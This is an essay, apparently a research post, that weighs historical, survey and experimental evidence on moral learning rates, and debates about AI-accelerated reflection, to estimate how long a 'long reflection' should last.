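Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some people in the fourth century BC thought slavery unjust because it rested on force. The earliest surviving attack on slaveholding as such is probably a sermon from about 380 AD by Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, who asked what price could buy a being made in the image of God. Organized opposition did not begin until some 1,300 years later.

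| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 380 | Gregory of Nyssa preaches against owning people |
| 1688 | Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sign a protest against slavery |
| 1776 | Philadelphia's Quakers forbid their members to own slaves |
| 1794 | France abolishes slavery in its colonies after a revolt in what is now Haiti |
| 1802 | Napoleon restores it |
| 1807 | Britain bans the slave trade |
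| 1833 | Britain passes a law to end slavery in most of its empire |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery again |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after a civil war |
| 1888 | Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to do so |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia abolishes slavery |
| 1981 | Mauritania becomes the last country to abolish it |

An abolitionist in 1800 could have used Gregory's argument almost unchanged, so a shortage of arguments doesn't explain most of the delay. People with power had to be persuaded or defeated. In Haiti the slaves freed themselves by force, and in the United States it took a war to end slavery.

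Historians disagree about how much moral conviction contributed to abolition even in Britain, where Parliament acted without a war. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so abolition cost Britain little. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it. If Drescher is right, moral conviction contributed a good deal. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition also depended heavily on one unusual campaign and might not have happened without it.

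Estimates of how long a reflection should last depend heavily on when the count starts. The abolition of slavery took about 1,600 years from Gregory's sermon and about 300 from the Germantown protest of 1688. The shorter figure seems the better guide to a period in which people are trying to find their mistakes, since hardly anyone was looking for this one before 1688.

### American views of same-sex relations

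Opinion can also move much faster. Since 1973 the General Social Survey, which interviews a sample of American adults every year or two, has asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018, according to *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021). Nearly all of the rise came after 1990, when the share was still 13.6 percent. The raw counts in the survey's *homosex* table give about 61 percent for 2022.

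Some of the change has since reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports on a similar question, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share of Americans who said yes rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 62 percent by May 2026. The four-year drop reversed almost a third of the 21-year rise, mostly because Republicans changed their views. Whichever view is right, Americans moved away from it during either the rise or the fall, so not all of this change can be learning.

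Other views hardly changed. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the same survey up to 2024, reports that nearly everyone continued to condemn extramarital affairs over five decades, while opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47 percent to about 20 percent. The paper's conjecture is that objections to immediate harm are more stable than objections based on religion or social norms. If so, opinion on affairs may have stayed the same because there was little error in it. But opinion can also stay the same because a society is failing to learn, and a survey can't distinguish the two.

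### Changed minds and new generations

A society's opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Rosenfeld points out in *Moving a Mountain* that replacement is slow because it has to wait for the older generations to die.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often adults change their minds for good. They used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which the same people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. Among people who give a new answer the second time, most will keep it the third time if they have really changed their minds, but about half will return to their old answer if their responses only vary around a fixed view.

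One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If they had only been switching answers at random, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, under 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly.

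Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. About 40 percent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and on most questions fewer than 1 percent of people changed lastingly in two years. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They used 536 data sets, one for each question in each panel. Fixed views with temporary wobbles fitted better in 71 percent of the data sets, lasting change fitted better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive.

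Four years is a short period, though. If a different 1 percent of people changed their minds every two years, a quarter would have done so after 50 years of adult life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, notes that longer studies find changes after major life transitions. Most adults probably keep most of their views, but less rigidly than the short panels suggest.

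Gay rights were the exception. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on all six of their questions on the subject, which they attribute to the issue's unusual prominence in those years. The table shows Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimates of how many points of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations came from people changing their minds and how many from generational replacement, in three periods. It also gives this split for the fall in average conservatism, from *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, which uses the same survey.

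| Change in opinion | Points from changed minds | Points from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of same-sex relations, 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| Acceptance of same-sex relations, 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| Acceptance of same-sex relations, 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Average conservatism, 1972–2024 | −4.6 | −11.8 |

Before 1991, younger and more tolerant people were already replacing their elders, but individuals were becoming less tolerant at about the same pace, so overall tolerance barely changed. Later, individuals also became more tolerant, and this contributed more than replacement did. The fall in conservatism, over two-thirds of which came from replacement, is more typical of the survey's questions.

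This matters for a long reflection because its participants may live far longer than people do now. In Bostrom's model of AI deployment, new medicine cuts the yearly death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400. In a population of constant size, generations would then replace one another 35 times more slowly. If replacement had been that slow in the past, and people had changed their minds at the same rate as they did, conservatism would have fallen by about 5 points instead of 16, and acceptance of same-sex relations would have risen by about 28 points between 1973 and 2018 instead of about 45. On questions where nearly all the change comes from replacement, opinion would almost stop changing.

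Long-lived people might not change their minds at today's rate. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign that people make lasting changes after age 30 in whether they call themselves liberal or conservative. If this is because brains age, medicine that keeps people young might keep them open to persuasion. If it is because people settle into a career and a circle of friends, someone who lives a thousand years might be open to change for one decade and then keep the same views out of habit for the remaining 970 years. In that case, on questions like conservatism, a reflection might have to last about three times as long to get equally far, unless people found some substitute for new generations. Nobody has evidence about which explanation would hold.

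### Philosophers

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have converged only weakly on the big questions of their subject, such as what the basic principles of morality are. He grants that they have made progress by finding new positions and better arguments, and that they are good at refuting specific claims. But they have not come to agree on the main answers as scientists have. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, while none of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement.

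Chalmers thinks this happens because philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. A good argument therefore tends to produce what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side repairs its theory and the disagreement continues. He allows that human equality may be an exception, on which philosophers converged along with everyone else. Under optimistic assumptions about which side is right, he guesses that, on the big questions of 1809, 10 to 20 percent more philosophers had true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809.

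Chalmers and David Bourget surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. The table counts those who skipped a question, and for the theories of right action it includes only people who chose a single theory.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56% | 60% |
| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 25% |
| Deontology (duties come first) | 26% | 19% |
| Consequentialism (only outcomes matter) | 24% | 21% |
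| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18% | 24% |

Some or all of these differences may come from changes to the survey rather than changes of opinion, because the second survey covered many more departments and made it easier to choose several theories at once. Even if opinions did change, the results show no convergence on what makes acts right. A different theory was the most popular in each year, with the support of about a quarter of philosophers both times.

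The same two processes operate among philosophers as among the public. PhilPeople, which publishes the survey results, compares answers over time from similar departments and from the people it invited to take part in 2009. On whether people can know anything without relying on experience, answers shifted toward yes in the departments but toward no among the people invited in 2009. Much of the difference between the two comparisons comes from younger staff who weren't in the first survey.

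Eleven years is very short for a debate like the one between consequentialists and deontologists, though that debate may itself be young. The philosopher Michael Huemer agrees that philosophy progresses more slowly than the natural sciences, but he finds no such debate among the ancients and thinks it perhaps began with David Hume and Immanuel Kant. If so, philosophers have been working on it for about 250 years, which is less time than organized abolitionists needed.

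### Whether the changes were progress

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Huemer also argues that the historical changes were moral learning. He points out that over the last few centuries, opinion in many cultures has moved toward the equal worth of persons and away from violence. It has done so on many separate questions, including slavery, torture, women's rights and the conquest of other countries. Random drift would not produce such a pattern. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that these liberal values are correct and that people have gradually come to see it.

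In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend moral progress without relying on moral realism. They argue that people evolved to be flexible about whom they care about. When outsiders seem to threaten them with violence, disease or competition for scarce goods, people limit their concern to their own group. In safe and prosperous conditions, they can extend it to strangers and even to animals. Moral progress is therefore real, but fear can reverse it. If they are right, existential security is a good setting for moral learning, and progress might then be faster than it was in the past, when most people were poor and often in danger.

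The main difficulty for both accounts is that people judge the past by the values they now hold. Even if a society's values changed at random, each generation would agree more with its recent ancestors than with its distant ones, and would conclude that people had been getting steadily wiser. Later approval of a moral change is therefore poor evidence of learning. Huemer's pattern across many questions is better evidence, but the cases aren't independent. European empires, trade and mass media spread one set of ideas around the world, and growing wealth and literacy could have pushed many societies the same way whether or not those ideas were true.

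The choice of cases also affects whether the past century looks like moral progress. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 45 percent thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, far more than a century ago. If that minority is right, the past hundred years may have brought moral decline on a major question.

The case for progress still seems strongest where people gave up a view after learning facts that bore on it, as when Americans who had thought they knew no gay people found out that some of their friends and relatives were gay. Kranjac and Wagmiller list such contact among the likely causes of the change, along with a shift in public debate from religion to civil rights, but their method can't separate one cause from another.

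### Whether a static society would learn more slowly

Larks predicts that a society freed from the pressures of war and commerce will think worse, which is almost the opposite of what Buchanan and Powell predict. Larks cites Japan, which shut out most of the world from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance in that time. Larks also thinks ideas that aren't aimed at truth have become more entrenched in universities than in business, because academics depend on their colleagues' approval while firms depend on results.

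Larks also argues from economics that without growth, one person can gain only if another loses, so people put their effort into politics instead of production. Moral appeals help people win these contests, and the arguments that spread will be the ones for giving their authors more. A ban on lying wouldn't help much, since people can mislead themselves by avoiding awkward questions or by rerunning an analysis until it gives the answer they want. Migration can also mislead, though MacAskill hoped it would show which societies are better. If one country raises children and another attracts them as adults, the second looks better even though it couldn't exist without the first.

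The point about self-serving moral argument is convincing, but the claim that competition corrects moral error is much less so. For centuries, planters in the Atlantic economy profited from using slaves, and market pressure helped slavery spread. A firm learns from the market whether its customers will pay, but it learns nothing about people who have no say in the bargain. Economic growth doesn't seem to determine how fast moral views change either, since the American economy grew no faster after 1990, when opinion on same-sex relations began to move, than in the two decades before. Growth might still be necessary for learning, even if it isn't enough.

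The best reply to Larks's objection is that a ban on only a few named acts would let trade, science and social experiment continue. Energy use could also grow by 2 percent a year for about 1,500 years before it reached the sun's whole output, since humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the sun gives off about 4 × 10^26. A reflection of a few centuries therefore need not cause stagnation. One of 10,000 years would have to do without growth in energy use for most of its length, so the objection is much stronger against the longest proposals.

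### The learning rates that fit the evidence

The table converts these cases into learning rates by counting all of each change as learning. The rate for slavery is based on the assumption that changes in the law had removed 99 percent of the error about it by 1981. The rate for philosophers is based on reading Chalmers's guess as 10 to 20 percentage points and assuming that 60 to 90 percent of their answers were wrong in 1809. The table includes Hilbert's problems for comparison.

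| Change | Period | Share of remaining error removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal slavery, from Gregory's sermon | 380–1981 | 0.3% |
| Legal slavery, from the Germantown protest | 1688–1981 | 1.6% |
| American disapproval of same-sex relations | 1973–1990 | 0.1% |
| American disapproval of same-sex relations | 1990–2018 | 2.6% |
| Philosophers on the big questions | 1809–2009 | 0.06–0.2% |
| Mathematicians on Hilbert's problems | 1900–2015 | 0.5% |

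The rate for a single question in a single country rose more than twentyfold within a few decades, so we are unlikely to find one natural speed of moral learning. The higher rates are also probably unrepresentative, because they come from errors that people noticed and corrected. Kiley and Vaisey observe that public attention is limited, so only a few beliefs can change this quickly at once. Suppose a society has 50 serious moral errors and can work on two at a time, reducing each by 2.6 percent a year. It would need about 90 years to remove nine-tenths of the error in each pair, and about 2,200 years to get through all 25 pairs.

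People might learn faster during a long reflection than they have historically. Few people in the past had the time or education to examine their values, and almost nobody organized a society for that purpose. AI might also speed up the work. Experiments on deliberation give some idea of how much extra time helps.

If each year of waiting loses 0.01 percent of the future, the stopping formula gives a best length for the reflection of about 200 years at the highest learning rate in the table and about 2,900 years at the lowest. The historical evidence can't narrow that range much. It also doesn't rule out a learning rate of zero, since the changes in moral views may have been drift rather than learning. In that case, the formula gives a best length of zero.

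## Experiments on giving people more time to deliberate

Researchers can isolate the effect of time in experiments because they decide how long people deliberate. The historical record doesn't allow this, because other things changed as time passed. But experiments usually give people only minutes or days, so they can show whether extra time helps early in a reflection, not whether it would still help after a century.

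### Two hours or twenty

Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, compared deliberations of four lengths. They randomly assigned 961 Americans to one of these deliberations and another 377 to a control group that only read the background material. The deliberations were about whether patients and doctors should be free to make any medical decision regardless of the evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. The table shows how much scores rose on a seven-question knowledge test and how far people moved, compared with the control group, toward the view that evidence should come before preferences in choosing a treatment.

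| Total time | Format | Rise in test score | Shift in attitude (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Reading only | 8.1 points | – |
| 2 hours | One meeting | 12.5 points | 0.00 |
| 5 hours | Four online meetings | 10.7 points | 0.00 |
| 6 hours | Two meetings, with online discussion in between | 11.6 points | 0.10 |
| 20 hours | Two and a half days, with experts | 17.2 points | 0.23 |

Longer discussion brought sharply diminishing gains in knowledge. Two hours of discussion added 4.4 points to what people gained from reading alone, and 20 hours added 9.1, so ten times as much time produced about twice the gain. The two-hour groups corrected about 8.5 percent of the errors that reading alone would have left, and the 20-hour groups about 15.5 percent. If every two hours had corrected the same share of the remaining errors as the first two, 20 hours would have corrected 59 percent.

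The stopping formula assumes a constant rate, but a falling rate makes a large difference over long periods. At the pace of the first two hours, people would correct nine-tenths of those errors in about 50 hours. If the pace kept slowing as it did between two and 20 hours, they would need about 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work. Neither figure is a serious forecast, since anyone could memorize seven answers in an afternoon. But an experiment lasting a few days can't show which curve moral learning would follow over centuries.

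The attitude in the table followed a different pattern, with only the 20-hour groups moving by a statistically significant amount. Carman and colleagues think it may have been the hardest to shift. Perhaps people need more time to reconsider a value than to learn a fact, which would be a reason for a longer reflection. But the evidence is thin, since only 96 people in the 20-hour groups answered the question. Those groups also questioned seven experts and discussed five case studies, while the two-hour groups met no experts and discussed one case. The two-hour groups moved about as far as the 20-hour groups on whether medical research matters more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

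The longer format didn't seem to tire people out. Those who attended for 20 hours rated the event's value at 3.7 out of 4, compared with 3.6 for those who attended for two hours. That is mildly encouraging, but two and a half days is too short to test for the boredom that might set in after decades.

### What remains after a weekend

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed American voters after they had attended America in One Room, an event held at a Dallas hotel over a long weekend in September 2019. The 523 participants discussed five areas of policy in small groups and questioned experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys without attending.

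The table gives participants' average scores from *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* on the 26 proposals that most divided Republicans from Democrats. A score of 0 is the most liberal and 10 the most conservative.

| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
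| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Views on immigration moved by more than a point over the weekend, but only about 29 percent of that shift was left ten months later. About a third of the overall shift remained, but even that seems to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compare the participants with the control group. They didn't ask the policy questions again after a full year.

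If people always lost their new views this quickly, a longer reflection would achieve little. Suppose they repeated the weekend every ten months, each weekend moved their views on immigration by 1.17 points, and 29 percent of the accumulated shift survived until the next. The total shift would never exceed about 1.65 points, however long they continued.

A long reflection might avoid this problem. Fishkin and colleagues point out that the participants went back to their usual friends and news sources during an unusually bitter presidential campaign. People in a long reflection would not return to their usual surroundings after a few days. The voters in Dallas also knew that the exercise would end soon, which may have made it easier to try out a new view and to drop it later.

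One difference, in how people planned to vote, did last. A year after the weekend, 59.5 percent of participants planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. Almost everyone would consider greater knowledge an improvement, but whether the change in voting plans was an improvement depends on which candidate deserved to win. Most experiments on deliberation have this limitation, because they measure how far opinions move and have no independent way to tell whether the new opinions are better.

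### Whether thinking longer drives people apart

People might also spend a long reflection building better defences of what they already believe, as Chalmers thinks philosophers do. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a very short period of reflection. They gave 1,173 Americans seven minutes to prepare before discussing a disputed policy in groups of three. Some reflected alone by answering written prompts. Others talked to an AI chatbot that questioned them about their reasoning without taking sides. The control group watched an unrelated video.

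Before the discussion, people who had reflected alone held slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video, by 0.14 standard deviations. This was one of many secondary comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, solitary thought is a poor model for a long reflection.

The extra thinking time made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved overall. People moved an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale if they had talked to the chatbot, 0.76 if they had reflected alone and 0.79 if they had watched the video. The chatbot users shifted more before the discussion and less during it. Preparation seems to have replaced part of the discussion's effect instead of adding to it.

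Reflecting with the chatbot did improve how well people argued. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those in the control group, while reflecting alone brought no detectable improvement. How people used the seven minutes therefore mattered more than simply having the time. These scores should be treated with some caution because the AI model that guided the reflection also produced them, although Li and colleagues checked them against another model and against human judgement on a sample of 108 messages.

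Discussion more often brings people together than drives them apart. In Dallas, the average Republican and the average Democrat moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 most divisive proposals. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the spread of opinion narrowed on 40 questions after deliberation and widened on four. But in the control group the spread widened on only one question, so deliberation may have caused little of the narrowing. These results don't rule out a slow division into rival schools, which would take much longer than a weekend to appear.

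### Whether years of practice make judgement more reliable

Studying professional philosophers can test the effects of longer deliberation, because many of them have thought about moral problems for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They tested whether participants' moral judgements changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the cases.

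Participants in one experiment rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In the switch case, someone can divert the boxcar to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. Of the participants who read the switch case first, 24 percent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45 percent of those who read the push case first. The order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as those of other academics.

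Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe plan and a risky one for dealing with a disaster. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky plan when the outcomes were given as numbers of deaths, but only 32 percent did when equivalent outcomes were given as numbers of people saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first boxcar case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants. They were no less affected by order or wording, even though the sample was large enough to detect fairly small differences. The extra thought did change their answers, since 39 percent of them rated the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 54 percent of the others.

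Expertise in ethics didn't reduce the order effect either. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally in one order and 56 percent did in the other. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent, though the difference between the groups could be chance. Later studies have confirmed that moral philosophers show order effects, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

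The comparison with specialists is more relevant to a long reflection than the 15-second delay, because it covers years of thought. It is weaker as an experiment, since nobody assigned people at random to become ethicists. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that more years of the same training would remove such biases. A society could address them more directly by varying the order and wording of its questions and giving less weight to judgements that depended on either. This would take little time, so these biases are a better argument for careful methods than for a longer reflection.

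### Whether moral argument changes what people do

Reflection would achieve little if people changed their opinions but not their behavior. Philosophy professors, for example, are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but they report eating it about as often. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether a class on the ethics of eating meat would affect what students bought for lunch.

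Researchers divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses into two groups. One read an argument against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. The share fell to 45 percent in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months covered by the data.

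That is a substantial effect for so little time. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would make no detectable difference to purchases. But the argument may not have caused the effect. All the instructors of the meat classes were vegetarians, some told their students so, and the share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27 to 59 percent depending on the instructor. Many students also watched all or part of an optional video that included footage of factory farms. And the charity class may have backfired, since its students were less inclined than the others to plan on avoiding luxuries.

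Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat. They could use that view as a standard for whether students had improved, although anyone who thinks those philosophers are wrong will reject that standard. The experiment compared one class with none, so it doesn't show how much a second or a hundredth class would have added.

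### Whether people give more freedom to those who have had time to think

A long reflection ends when people lift its restrictions, and they may be more willing to do so if they trust what others have concluded. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) examined a small-scale version of this trust in a preregistered experiment. In it, 2,702 Americans set rules for a stranger playing a game. The player could open up to 25 boxes and win $20 for each, but one unknown box would wipe out all the winnings. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes. Some learned that the player would decide at once, and others that the player would have a day to think.

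The rule-makers expected the average player to open about 11 boxes after a day's thought and about 12 without it. On average, they thought the right number was 9.6, so they expected the wait to bring players closer to it. But they set almost the same cap for players who waited (17.7 boxes) as for those who didn't (17.4). Grossmann let another group of rule-makers choose whether to impose the one-day wait. About 39 percent imposed it, and their caps were no looser than those of the rest.

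Grossmann measured what rule-makers expected, not whether the extra day led to better decisions. Even the expected change is an improvement only for people who favour caution, because opening 12 or 13 boxes gives the highest average winnings. A day's wait in a game of chance is also very different from centuries of moral argument. But the result gives some reason to doubt that people would lift a ban on irreversible acts just because others had thought about those acts for longer.

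## Clock time, subjective time and reflection done by AI

If AI systems did most of the reflecting, people would need far more trust than Grossmann's rule-makers showed, because they would have to act on conclusions they hadn't reached themselves. Nearly all the proposals that cut the period from millennia to years or months rely on such trust.

### The case for months or years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Based on 2025 trends, they expected AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent for human research effort. Once AI research effort matches human research effort, the combined total will grow far faster than it ever has.

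Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows 10-million-fold, which produces a little over 300 years of progress.

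MacAskill once suggested a million years for the long reflection, but he has since applied this reasoning to its length. In a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of *Viatopia*, he writes that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". *For A Deep Reflection* uses the same argument to claim that a few years with AI might achieve more than 1,000 years without it. Stefan Torges writes in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) that people in the field now take seriously the idea of a reflection lasting weeks or months.

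The model implies higher figures than these. At 300 years of progress per decade, 1,000 years of progress would take about 33 years. In such models, progress grows roughly with the logarithm of research effort, so the aggressive scenario, in which effort grows 10^14-fold, should only about double the pace. The first 1,000 years of progress would still take about 15 years, and 10,000 would take well over a century.

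These figures are averages over all technology, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress in fields that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics, than in fields that have to wait for experiments. They also point out that an AI system could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. That would help with long chains of argument and reply. Ethics needs few experiments, so it could speed up more than most fields if AI systems are good at it.

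### Questions without checkable answers

AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but no such check exists for a moral theory. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects that research into what AI systems should aim for will be harder to automate than experiments, because nothing verifies what counts as progress. Another Forethought article, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), argues that AI systems probably gain most from extra computing in fields like mathematics and hacking, where they can more easily recognize a small step forward.

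Those are arguments, not measurements, and there is little direct evidence about AI and philosophy. MacAskill has worked on a new theory of population ethics, the saturation view, on which further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he said that ChatGPT Pro had helped him enormously by letting him formalize mathematical parts of the theory that were beyond his training. This is one person's report about an older model, and the model helped him with the part of philosophy that people can check.

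AI can change people's minds quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But conspiracy theories are factual claims, and the AI had good evidence against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the same persuasive skill could spread a false moral view.

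A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* doubts that present kinds of AI can think creatively at all, and concludes that any reflection would go at human speed. AI's record in mathematics makes this doubt about creativity hard to accept. But AI systems may be creative and still be unable to tell their good moral ideas from their bad ones.

Researchers could help to find out by adapting a proposal from Cotton-Barratt, which is to take a language model trained only on old texts and work out how to get it to rederive later theoretical ideas. For ethics, they could use texts from before 1688, when the Germantown settlers protested against slavery, and see whether the model came to condemn slavery without prompting. If it did, that would be better evidence than any now available. However, the test would assume that the modern view is correct, and the texts would include some by early critics of slavery.

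### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks the argument for a short reflection confuses learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about facts, including mathematical ones, while becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning enormously, but in his view people can change their values only through "engagement, experience, and practice". That takes about a human lifetime, or perhaps several generations.

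People can delegate learning because they already rely on experts for most of what they know. Torges expects them to defer to AI systems in the same way once those systems have repeatedly proved right, though some groups will reject findings they dislike. Understanding the findings would take people longer than accepting them.

To show why becoming is different, Torges imagines an AI system that scans his brain, runs a vast number of simulations, and reports that with enough reflection he would come to value a particular crystal structure above everything else. He doesn't value it now, and the report doesn't change that. He compares this to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative choice, which changes a person in ways they can't fully know beforehand. For example, someone can read everything about parenthood and still not know what being a parent will be like.

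#### Which version of a person to consult

Following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Torges argues that nobody can say which simulation is the right one. An idealization procedure specifies what a person should have before stating their considered values, such as more facts, more time or a calmer mind. Different procedures may give different answers. The order in which people learn the facts could also matter, as a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out, because what they learn early affects how they understand the rest. Averaging the answers doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to choose how to average them. Even if every procedure gave the same answer, Torges says, he would learn what he would eventually conclude, but not whether that later self has any authority over him now.

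The last step goes too far. If every reasonable procedure led a person to give up a wish for revenge, most people would see that as a reason to doubt the wish. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the example of someone about to drink a liquid they don't know is poisoned. If they learn that they would refuse it if they knew more, they have a reason to refuse it now. Torges could reply that the drinker already wants to live, so the news corrects a mistake about the drink without changing their goals.

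That is a good reply where basic values are concerned. But many past moral errors were more like the poisoned drink, because they rested on false beliefs that AI could help correct. Nobody knows how much of today's moral error is of this kind, though the answer greatly affects how long the reflection should last.

#### Predictions that change the choice

An AI system might instead predict what someone will decide. Torges objects that the person will hear the prediction before deciding and may react to it. If only one prediction would still be true after they heard it, either they would have decided that way anyway or the prediction caused the decision. If they would defy any prediction, none that they heard could be true. Sometimes any of several predictions could come true once the person heard it. For example, someone might become cynical if told they would become cynical, but generous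 if told they would become generous. The AI system would then choose the person's character by choosing which prediction to give. Torges concludes that a prediction cannot replace a person's own reflection.

Torges is right to worry about self-fulfilling predictions, which would give whoever controls the AI a way to shape people's values without arguing for anything. But predictions can save people time and still leave the choice to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would try ten ways of life for five years each before settling on one. If reliable predictions ruled out eight, that person could settle after ten years instead of 50 and would still have lived through the change. Torges also thinks AI can serve as a mentor, coach or friend, and good mentors save people time.

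Becoming might also go faster if people's minds ran faster. Torges's argument implies that a person has to live through a change of values. This requires a certain amount of subjective time, which sets a minimum clock time only because human brains run at one speed. A person who moved into software and ran 1,000 times faster could live through 50 years of change in about 18 days. Torges says that whoever comes out of a simulation is somebody else. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true, and a civilization that moved everyone into software to save time would be acting on one answer before it had reflected on whether that answer was right.

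#### Deferring to strangers

People could let AI systems decide for them instead of going through the reflection themselves. Torges replies that they would still have to choose which system to trust, for instance one that serves their present values, one that serves the values they would come to hold, or one that follows the moral facts. If they chose their simulated future selves, they would be handing power to strangers. After thousands of years of reflection, those selves might want a world that people today neither understand nor care about but would have to live in.

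A slow reflection, like a fast one, ends with strangers to today's values in charge. But a fast reflection puts them in charge while people with today's values are still alive, whereas during a slow one everyone lives among people who share most of their values. Torges's objection is therefore strong for decisions about Earth and much weaker for decisions about galaxies that nobody now alive will visit.

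#### The exception for moral realism

Torges allows that learning would be enough if there were moral facts and anyone who grasped them felt an overwhelming motive to act on them. On every other view, he thinks, some becoming is still needed, because people can learn what is right and not care.

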